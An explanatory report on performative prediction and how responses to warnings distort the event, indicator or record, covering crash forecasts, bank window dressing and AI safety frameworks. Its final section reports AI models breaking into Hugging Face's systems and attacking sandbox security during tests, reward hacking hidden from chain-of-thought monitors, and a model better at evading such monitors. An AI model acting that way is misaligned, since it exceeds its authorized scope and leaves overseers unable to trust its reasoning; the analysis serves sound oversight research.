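*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. Programmers usually train a model on past data and assume future data will be similar, but the model's predictions may change what people do. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), cautions against equating this research with Goodhart's law.

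Researchers in this field distinguish stable forecasts from optimal ones. A stable forecast fits what happens after its publication at least as well as any other available forecast would have. An optimal forecast gives the best result after accounting for how people would react to each available forecast. The best result depends on the goal, which could be accuracy or fewer crashes.

In the example where the risk is 0.6 − 0.5a, these goals lead to three different announcements:

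| Goal | Announcement | Resulting crash risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the risk correctly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.240 |
| Get the best Brier score | 0.425 | 0.3875 | 0.239 |
| Prevent as many crashes as possible | 1 | 0.1 | 0.900 |

A forecaster who wants the best score has an incentive to exaggerate slightly, because this moves the risk further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict, though the gain is tiny in this example. To prevent crashes, a forecaster would instead announce that one is certain, and would be wrong nine times in ten. This could work once or twice, but after several false alarms investors would presumably stop reacting, and the formula for the risk would no longer hold.

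A forecaster can reduce error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the forecast to the world as it is, while steering means pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Steering can be dangerous when more than one forecast would make itself true. If the risk of a crash could settle at either 0.5 or 0.95, the expected Brier scores would be 0.25 and about 0.05, where lower is better. A forecaster paid for accuracy would therefore do much better by making a crash almost certain.

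*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proposes a remedy. The forecaster treats the event's current probability as fixed, chooses the forecast that best fits it, and repeats this after people have reacted. If the process settles, the final forecast is honest, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. But the forecast it settles on can depend on the starting forecast. In the bank example, a forecaster who started at 0.5 would cause runs, see 90% of banks fail, and revise the forecast to 0.9. Every later observation would confirm 0.9, so the forecaster would never learn that announcing 0.1 would also have been correct.

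This can happen even when the forecaster cares only about accuracy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which repeatedly refitting a model leads to a stable forecast that, once people react to it, has the largest error of any available. A warning system can therefore fit all the data collected since its launch and still be a poor choice.

### Whether informed investors would ignore a warning

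In the hazard-rate model behind the log-periodic curve, investors already know the risk of a crash and the rising price compensates them for it, which suggests that a warning might have no effect. Sornette wrote that if traders learned to read the log-periodic pattern and acted on it, "the crashes would still probably happen", but he did not test this.

Historical evidence gives the claim some support. In the US industry booms that Greenwood and colleagues studied, the average return matched the market's even though about half of the booms crashed. An investor who knew those odds and cared only about the average return therefore had no reason to sell. Following a correct warning that gave no date could also have been expensive, because prices usually kept rising for months before they peaked.

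But a forecast leaves the price unchanged only if investors already know what it contains. In the same passage, Sornette argues that prices hold information that most traders have not yet learned to read. Publishing that information would tell them something new. Suppose investors put the daily chance of a crash that halves the price at 0.5%, and accept a daily rise of 0.25% in return. A credible forecast then puts the chance at 1%. They now need a rise of 0.5% a day, and if they don't expect the price to rise that fast, they will sell until it is low enough to offer that return. The forecast will then have lowered the price, although the bubble may continue from there.

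The claim also assumes that investors do not mind risk. Those who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell after a fall, even if they expect prices to recover. Their lenders share in the losses from a crash but not in the gains from a boom, so a warning can persuade them to cut credit even when shareholders with no debts have good reason to keep their shares.

Another reason for doubt is Johansen and Sornette's view that news only triggers the fall of a market that is already unstable. They argue that without the Russian crisis, other news would have set off the fall of August 1998 within about a month. A widely believed crash warning would surely count as bad news, so on this view it could bring a crash forward by a few weeks but would not be the underlying cause.

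The claim is much more convincing for a warning that repeats what investors already know or gives no date than for one that contains new information or reaches lenders and regulators.

### The event, the indicator and the record

A response to a warning can change the predicted event, the indicator, or the record that people use to score the warning. Investors who sell early, or a supervisor who makes banks raise capital, can change whether a crisis happens. A bank that moves loans out of the measured total changes the indicator but may leave the danger unchanged. Someone who decides afterwards which outcomes to count as successes changes only the record.

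The hypothetical sample of 1,000 country-years from the start of this report shows how each of these affects the score. The first row is the original case, and each other row changes one thing.

| Response | Actual crises | Alarms counted as right | Alarms counted as false | Missed crises | Share of alarms counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 40 | 30 | 192 | 10 | 13.5% |
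| Event: officials prevent 15 of the crises that would have followed alarms | 25 | 15 | 207 | 10 | 6.8% |
| Event: alarms cause 10 extra crises | 50 | 40 | 182 | 10 | 18.0% |
| Indicator: banks hide lending, and 10 correct alarms never sound | 40 | 20 | 192 | 20 | 9.4% |
| Record: a scorer counts 15 false alarms as prevented crises, without evidence | 40 | 45 | 177 | 10 | 20.3% |

In the table, the system that prevents 15 crises has the worst score, and the one that causes 10 crises scores better than the original. Rewriting the record gives the best score. But the record also changes when the event itself changes, even if everyone reports it honestly. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because they worked.

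Each kind of change needs its own check. Researchers can test whether a warning changed the event by comparing what happened with similar cases in which the forecaster made the same prediction but kept it sealed. Supervisors can test whether banks have distorted an indicator by comparing it with a second measure of the same risk that has no consequences for the banks. The forecaster can protect the record by publishing the scoring rule before the outcome is known, including what evidence would be enough to count a crisis as prevented.

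## Evidence that banks and investors respond to warnings and indicators

Banks and investors react to official assessments, but researchers have mostly measured these reactions in share prices and year-end accounts. There is much less evidence that a warning has ever caused or prevented a financial crisis.

### Share prices after central banks' reports

Many central banks publish a financial stability report, usually twice a year, on the dangers facing banks and markets. Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2011), in *Central bank communication on financial stability*, collected 367 of these reports and 768 speeches and interviews by governors, from 37 central banks between 1996 and September 2009. They used software to score each text's optimism from its wording, then labelled the top third optimistic and the bottom third pessimistic.

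They then estimated how each country's financial shares would have performed without the report. Their model predicted daily returns mainly from world financial shares and the recent trend and volatility of the country's own financial shares. They fitted it only to days with no report or speech in the 60 trading days before or after. The table gives the average difference between actual and predicted returns.

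| Tone of report | After 4 trading days | After 25 | After 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | +0.4% | +2.2% | +3.1% |
| Neutral | +0.1% | +0.7% | +2.1% |
| Pessimistic | −0.7% | −0.3% | +0.3% |

Over the longer run, shares beat the model's prediction by 3.1% after optimistic reports and by 2.1% after neutral ones. Much of the 3.1% gain may therefore have arisen because the model predicted too little growth. The difference after 25 days is better evidence that optimistic reports raised prices.

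The pessimistic reports are the most relevant to crash warnings. Shares did worse than predicted over the first four days after 61% of these reports, more often than chance would explain. However, the average shortfall was not statistically significant and had disappeared after 20 days. The journal version, *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (2014), concluded that pessimistic reports had no effect comparable to that of optimistic ones.

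During the crisis that began in 2007, the reports no longer moved shares in the expected direction, but governors' speeches began to affect them. Financial shares returned 3.6% more than the model predicted in the 25 trading days after an optimistic speech, while pessimistic speeches had almost no effect. This result is less certain than the one for reports, because governors chose when to speak and tended to do so after shares had fallen. After such falls, the model predicted more, so an ordinary rebound could look like a response to the speech.

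The Bank of England's reports seem to have had no such effect. Harris, Karadotchev and colleagues (2019), in *Have FSRs got news for you?*, studied 73 British banks and other financial firms and found no unusual share returns, on average, when the reports came out. This average could hide gains after optimistic reports and losses after pessimistic ones. But Harris and colleagues also found that the reports' tone and policy announcements were predictable, which would leave investors little to react to.

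The best evidence that a warning can change people's behaviour comes from a randomized experiment in *Toothless tiger with claws?* (Beutel, Metiu and Stockerl, 2021). Compared with people who received no warning, those who received one from the central bank thought a financial crisis was more likely and wanted fewer risky assets. Because the warning went to people chosen at random, other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain this. But the experiment showed people the warning, and few members of the public would read a financial stability report.

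### Stress-test results

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession and whether it would have enough capital left. In *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues studied 12 American and European tests from 2010 to 2018. When a bank passed, its shares rose more than market movements would explain, and the cost of insuring its debt against default fell. The opposite happened when a bank failed the test.

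Investors are more likely to learn something new from a stress-test result than from a stability report, because the result is about a particular bank, while the report mostly describes the whole system. But supervisors can stop a bank that fails the test from paying dividends or make it raise capital, so when its shares fall, investors may be reacting to the penalty as well as to the information about risk.

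### Has a warning ever hastened or prevented a crisis?

The clearest case of a warning that hastened a collapse is that of IndyMac, a large Californian mortgage lender. On 26 June 2008 the US senator Charles Schumer released his letters to regulators saying that the bank might fail. Depositors withdrew $1.3 billion, about 7% of all deposits, over the next 11 business days, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, blamed Schumer. The US Treasury's inspector general later concluded that the run had affected the timing of the failure, but that the underlying cause was the unsafe way the bank had been managed.

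The inspector general's account is more convincing, because the supervisor had its own record to defend and IndyMac was already losing money on its mortgages. The warning probably made the bank fail sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

The American stress test of spring 2009 is the best candidate for a helpful warning. Supervisors examined the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine did so without new government capital, and the banking panic subsided. But the government had promised to supply any capital that investors would not, the Federal Reserve was buying bonds on a huge scale, and bank shares had been recovering since March, two months before the results. The test may have helped to end a crisis that was already under way, but the evidence is not enough to separate its effect from that of the government and Federal Reserve support.

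Neither case shows that a public warning caused or prevented a national financial crisis, and there seems to be no well-documented case that does.

### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

There is stronger evidence that banks change the indicators used to judge them. Each year supervisors score the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank with a high enough score is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and must hold extra capital of at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets. According to SUERF's *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, banks report the data for the score only for the end of the business year, so a bank can reduce its requirement by shrinking briefly at that time, a practice known as window dressing.

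A small change in a bank's score can reduce the capital it needs by billions of euros. The extra capital requirement is 1.5% of risk-weighted assets for scores from 230 to 329 and 1% for scores from 130 to 229. Suppose a bank scores 235 and holds 6% of all privately traded derivatives, measured by notional value (the face amount on which payments are calculated). Derivatives measured this way make up one-fifteenth of the score, so they give the bank 40 points (6% is 600 hundredths of a per cent, and 600 ÷ 15 = 40). If the bank cuts its derivatives by 15% in the last days of December, it loses about 6 points and drops to 229. With €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it then needs €5 billion less capital. It can rebuild its derivatives in January, so it is as large and dangerous as before for most of the year.

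The scores are relative, so window dressing by a few banks affects the others. If one bank reports fewer derivatives, every other bank's share of the total rises, and a bank that changed nothing may have to hold more capital. Supervisors may then require the extra capital from the wrong banks.

In *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at the end of the year. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain and at banks that could adjust their balance sheets more easily, which suggests that the capital rule was at least partly responsible. But other factors may also have contributed, since most banks' financial years end on 31 December, when trading is quiet and many companies adjust their accounts to impress investors.

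The research behind the SUERF article addresses this problem with a difference-in-differences design. It tests whether year-end behaviour changed more after the rule came in at the banks the rule affected than at other banks. A holiday lull would affect both groups and existed before the rule, so the comparison removes its effect. The study attributes about half of the year-end fall in the notional value of privately traded derivatives to the rule. That half is about €30 trillion a year, or 5% of the world total.

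The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disputes this for its own members. In *GSIB scores and window dressing*, it examined US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear case of systematic window dressing. Its members would have to hold more capital if supervisors decided otherwise. That is a reason to treat its analysis with caution, but does not refute it. American banks may also behave differently from banks elsewhere.

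Year-end cuts can also do harm. The 2022 published version of *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* warns that markets may work less well when large banks withdraw some services at the same time. A rule meant to make the financial system safer could then strain it for a few days each year.

Averaging the data over the year would remove most of the incentive. If the hypothetical bank cut its derivatives by 15% for ten days, its daily average for the year would fall by only 0.4%. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the Basel Committee asked for views on monthly, quarterly and daily averages and preferred daily ones. The drawback is that banks would have to pay to collect and check the figures every day.

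### Loans that move to other lenders

When regulators limit some lenders, borrowers can turn to others, which economists call leakage. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek measured it in Britain from 1998 to 2007. British regulators set a separate capital requirement for each bank they supervised and changed it from time to time. These requirements did not apply to the British branches of foreign banks, whose home countries set their capital rules.

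When the requirements rose, the regulated banks lent less and the foreign branches lent more. For every £3 that the regulated banks cut, the branches lent about £1 more, so total lending fell by about £2. A supervisor who looked only at the regulated banks would have overestimated the fall by about half.

The limit still had an effect, since two-thirds of the reduction remained after leakage. Leakage can also lower the risk if the new lender has more capital than the old one. But the borrower still has the debt, and the British authorities had less control over the new lender.

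Leakage distorts an indicator much more easily if the indicator covers only regulated banks. The credit-to-GDP gap counts lending by both British banks and foreign branches, so moving a loan from one to the other would not reduce it.

### Stock-return predictors after publication

An indicator can also become less useful even when everyone reports it honestly. Economists have found many characteristics, such as a company's size or its shares' recent performance, that seem to predict which shares will outperform. If investors read the research and buy the favoured shares, their buying should push up prices and leave less profit for later investors.

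McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested this on 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that the predictor favoured most and betting against the fifth it favoured least. They compared three periods:

- the years covered by the original study, when the average return was 0.58% a month
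- the years between the end of those data and publication, about four and a half on average, when the return was 26% lower
- the years after publication, when it was 58% lower

The middle period makes it possible to separate investor learning from statistical bias. Researchers who try many predictors will find some that worked only by luck, and these should stop working as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read about them. A predictor that reflects a real risk, for which investors want to be paid, should keep working after publication. If investors are learning from the research, a predictor's return should fall further once the research is published.

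Luck can therefore account for at most the first 26%, and probably for less, since some investors read early drafts. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall, at least 32% of the original return, to publication. Other evidence supports this. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and so did bets against the shares predicted to do badly. Predictors also kept more of their power where the shares were risky or hard to trade, which makes the predictors expensive to exploit.

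The split may be less clear than these figures suggest. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, from the fund manager CFM, found that the year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how much predictors weakened, with those published later weakening more. This could be due to more money going into published strategies, or to researchers searching harder and finding more flukes. Measures of overfitting also helped to predict which strategies would weaken.

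These predictors rank shares against one another and do not forecast crashes. Investors can profit from a small mispricing every month, which gives researchers thousands of monthly returns to study. A crash indicator may be tested only a few times in a generation, which is too few for anyone to measure a 32% loss of accuracy. But it is still useful to divide its record into the same three periods. The credit gap, for example, still gave warnings in several countries after it was published but before regulators tied capital requirements to it.

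### The outcome that nobody can observe

As with China's large credit gap, nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had not acted on a warning. Suppose governments act on 20 warnings and two crises follow. The record would be the same whether six crises would have occurred without action, in which case acting on the warnings prevented four, or only two, in which case it prevented none.

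Comparing governments that acted with those that did not can also mislead, because governments are more likely to act when the danger is greater. Suppose 100 countries receive a warning and the 50 in most danger act on it. Without action, 40% of those 50 and 20% of the others would have a crisis. If acting halves the risk, each group has ten crises, so the comparison shows no effect even though acting prevented ten crises.

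More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* makes the related point that when two things in a market may influence each other, different accounts of which is the cause can fit the data equally well unless somebody intervenes and changes one of the two things.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to compare similar places where the authorities acted differently for reasons unrelated to the danger. The economists Gary Richardson and William Troost found such a case in Mississippi, which was split between the Atlanta and St Louis Federal Reserve districts. When a banking panic began in November 1930, the Atlanta Fed lent freely to banks in trouble and the St Louis Fed did not. Between July 1930 and July 1931, the number of banks fell by 10% in the Atlanta part of the state, from 135 to 121, and by 20% in the St Louis part, from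 165 to 132.

This is good evidence that official action can save banks, though the Atlanta Fed was responding to a panic, not a forecast. Researchers can use the same method when places respond to a warning at different times, but such cases are rare, and the comparison depends on losses in the place that acts late. The places also have to be separate enough that a policy in one doesn't affect the other. If one country restricts lending and its banks lend more in a neighbouring country, the added risk there makes the policy look more effective than it was.

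Forecasts of a bank's vulnerability can be tested more often than forecasts of crashes, because the test does not require a crisis. A supervisor might predict that a 20% fall in property prices would cost a bank €3 billion. If prices later fall by 10%, the bank's actual losses give some idea of whether the estimate was reasonable. The supervisor can also check whether the bank reduced its exposure after the warning. If it did, the warning worked even if property prices never fall.

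The drawback is that a good score on vulnerability may be a poor guide to crises. Losses from a small shock may not show what a large one would do, especially if banks all sell the same assets at once. Banks can also distort a measure of vulnerability, as they do with the G-SIB score.

A confidential warning reaches people who can act on it, with less risk of causing a run. Born and colleagues cite the economist Alex Cukierman's argument that a central bank may do harm by publishing what it privately knows about trouble at some banks. But secrecy leaves depositors and investors unprotected, because they may put savings in a bank or buy its shares while officials know it is in danger. Confidentiality also does not solve the problem of scoring warnings, since officials may act on a warning and change the outcome it predicted.

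A sealed forecast can't affect the outcome it predicts, as long as nobody who knows the forecast acts on it. The Financial Bubble Experiment sealed its forecasts to test their accuracy. To measure the effect of warnings as well, a forecaster could seal a randomly chosen half and publish the rest. The sealed half would show how often the forecasts come true when nobody reacts, and the difference between the halves would show the effect of publishing them.

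But a secret warning protects nobody. Suppose 30% of sealed warnings would be followed by a crisis and publication would halve this to 15%. The forecaster would need about 120 independent warnings in each half, sealed and published, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. By then, publishing the sealed half could have prevented about 18 crises. Collecting that many warnings of national banking crises would also take decades.

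The harm done by keeping forecasts secret depends on how good they are. Sealing the forecasts of an unproven method does little harm, because people would gain little from acting on them. If the sealed forecasts keep coming true, the case for publishing the next one becomes stronger, but publishing it makes its accuracy hard to measure again.

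## How AI developers' responses can distort AI warning signals

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and what the developer will do if a model acquires them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have followed. These frameworks work much like the official crash warnings in earlier sections, except that the company that issues the warning also pays for the response.

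Like banks and investors, AI developers can change the event, the indicator or the record when they respond to a warning. Some of these effects are observed, meaning that a developer's documents or staff report them. Others are plausible, meaning that the incentive exists but nobody has documented the result, and a few are unsupported.

### How a framework works as an alarm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given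 only a general goal.

The alarm has four steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. Each test has a score, fixed beforehand, at which the model may have reached a threshold.
2. If the results leave doubt, experts examine the model more closely.
3. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendations.
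4. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI wants to prevent disasters that kill or badly injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its warning should come when a model becomes able to contribute to such a disaster, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The warning is thus a claim of vulnerability, with no date or probability attached. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one.

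OpenAI writes the rule, runs the test and judges the result itself. The largest banks also report the figures that determine their own capital requirements, but supervisors write the formula for those requirements and enforce them.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and monitoring of the model's reasoning. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

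So the warning changed what OpenAI did, although the only evidence for this is the company's own account, and the warning was not the only cause. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in response, including some of Astra's. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would have done in response to Astra's test results alone.

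Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI had expected to update the rules before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting them when Astra came close.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

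This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it covers less than the definition, which requires zero-days in "many" critical systems or a new kind of attack from start to finish. OpenAI based the designation on its whole investigation, and outsiders have seen only part of it.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model in September, at first allowing only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with other defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Such interruptions would be a second kind of false alarm, affecting customers.

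OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the halt rule depends on when OpenAI specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and neither announcement gives that date.

### Why an absence of harm would not show a false alarm

If nobody uses Astra for a severe attack in the year after its release, a critic might conclude that OpenAI exaggerated, and OpenAI might conclude that its safeguards worked. The lack of a severe attack would be poor evidence for either conclusion.

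Suppose that, if Astra is as capable as OpenAI believes, the chance of a severe attack is 10% a year without safeguards and 1% with them. If OpenAI overrated the model, the chance is 0.1%. With safeguards, the chance of a year without a severe attack is then 99% if the warning was right and 99.9% if it was wrong. Someone who initially thought the warning had a 50% chance of being right would lower that to 49.8% after such a year. Even if OpenAI had added no safeguards, the figure would fall only to 47.4%.

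The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever severe attacks are unlikely in any one year. China's credit gap raises the same problem, except that nobody can test whether a country would have had a crisis. Testers can check whether a model has an ability by switching off its safeguards and trying it on an isolated system, and software makers can confirm the zero-days it finds. The claim about ability can therefore be right or wrong regardless of what attackers do.

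A warning can also remove some of the danger it describes. OpenAI reported that it was disclosing Astra's two zero-days to the software's maintainers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, described a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. The disclosure of the zero-days is observed, but any reduction in severe attacks is only plausible so far. Repairs could also lower an unchanged model's score on a later test against the updated software.

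The Critical label soon became more common. On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released a cheaper Critical model to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, also rated Critical, followed in November. OpenAI may now have adequate safeguards, or it may have become used to the risk. Readers cannot tell which from the label alone, just as a capital buffer above zero stopped being a clear warning once regulators began to require one in normal times.

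### Labels given as a precaution

In April 2025 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High threshold in any category, according to the models' system card. Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to apply the safeguards for that level anyway. In February 2026 it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

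In late 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, so the approach was a standing practice by then.

With precautionary labels, a developer misses fewer dangerous models, but each label is less informative about what the tests found. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 20 have a dangerous ability. A developer could label a model only when tests clearly show the ability or, as a precaution, whenever tests cannot rule it out.

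| Rule for the label | Dangerous models labelled | Dangerous models missed | Other models labelled | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests clearly show the ability | 14 | 6 | 4 | 78% |
| Tests cannot rule it out | 19 | 1 | 40 | 32% |

The second rule catches five more dangerous models but also adds safeguards to 36 more that do not need them. That may be worthwhile if the safeguards impose little burden. But someone who uses the labels to track how fast AI is becoming dangerous would count 59 dangerous models under the second rule, compared with 18 under the first, when the true number is 20.

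OpenAI has said that some of its labels were precautionary, so this effect on the label has been observed. With Astra, OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and later that it believed the model had reached it. The effect is also easy to correct, because readers lose little information if they know which of these two meanings a label has.

Anthropic had a similar experience. In May 2025 it switched on a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good case that its models added little to the risk of chemical and biological weapons. More than nine months later, even after paying for a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but slower studies finish only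 after more powerful models are available.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

AI developers can more easily take precautions when they can afford the response. Anthropic could put the ASL-3 protections in place at reasonable cost, but its policy implied that at higher thresholds it might have to stop developing models, possibly for years.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which no longer implies that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The new version also turned protection against model theft by foreign governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised two new kinds of document, a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

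Version 3.0 also dropped a threshold. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 keeps only the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could replace a junior researcher but not double the speed of progress would therefore have triggered a warning under the old policy but not under the new one. Anyone scoring Anthropic's warnings over time has to apply both definitions to every model to avoid mistaking a change in the rule for a change in the danger.

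Anthropic gave three main reasons for the new policy: the evidence near a threshold was too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, added another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

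So there is evidence of the pressure, in the testimony of someone who felt it. A distorted result is plausible but undocumented, and it would be hard to detect. If a case is truly ambiguous, nobody can show that a single decision in the company's favour was wrong. Ten such decisions in a row would be more suspicious, since ten fair coin tosses all come up heads only about once in 1,000 attempts, but there have been far too few cases for such a test.

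A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, liked the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the company might accept a little more risk each time because it has no fixed line. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thought it better to do so openly than to break them quietly later.

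Karnofsky replies that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression that the policy was binding. The old policy also allowed exceptions. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version it could consider doing so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research group GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3.0. They came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept, but note that the company still largely evaluates its own work.

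Their view is reasonable because a smaller penalty for issuing a warning should make Anthropic more willing to issue one, but the warning will then achieve less. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends partly on whether Anthropic now reports crossed thresholds more readily, which outsiders can check over the next few years. They will need to track changes in the policy's wording, because it had already reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026.

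The timing does not show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid an imminent alarm. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year and did not think the catastrophic risk from existing models was high. But the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, so Anthropic revised the promise as models approached the point where keeping it would have become burdensome.

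OpenAI's decisions partly fit the same pattern. In November it declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. The 2025 framework requires only stronger security for such a model, so the declaration required relatively little of OpenAI. The Critical label for the first Astra is a counterexample because it came with a halt rule, although OpenAI already considered the safeguards ready when it applied the label.

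### Training that improves the warning measure

A developer can also change an indicator by training a model on the behaviour the indicator measures. The model may become safer, or it may stay just as dangerous and set off fewer alarms.

Refusals are a simple example. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Refusing protects the public, but Astra still has the ability to help with cyberattacks, so the framework requires testing ability on a version that seldom refuses. Refusals also protect less against repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, though OpenAI's other safeguards might still stop the attack.

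Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Monitors read this reasoning because a model that goes on to cheat at a task often writes that it will. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts, often using another model called a grader, and makes the behaviour that scored well more common. If the grader sees the reasoning and marks down any mention of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

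For example, suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions it in 80 of them. After such training, it cheats on 90 and mentions it in 9. The safety monitor's alarms have fallen by 89% but cheating by only 10%, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

OpenAI says it hides the reasoning from automated graders. It described this practice in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, as part of its guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. Hiding the reasoning removes the direct reward for making it look clean. Some indirect reward may remain, because graders still score the answers, and habits a model learns in its answers could spread to its reasoning.

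In some training of recent OpenAI models, graders accidentally saw the models' reasoning. OpenAI argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful to monitors, and Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed. The claim that the exposure damaged this warning signal is therefore unsupported.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes a more worrying result from OpenAI's own report on those models. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Training may have caused this by accident, or a more capable model may be better at evasion. Either way, a monitor's failure to flag anything is now weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was a few months earlier.

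A developer needs a second measure that played no part in training to find out whether the training removed a hazard or only its symptoms. OpenAI built one from the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a way to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had trained Astra with particular attention to staying within its authorized scope, so the test may have resembled its training.

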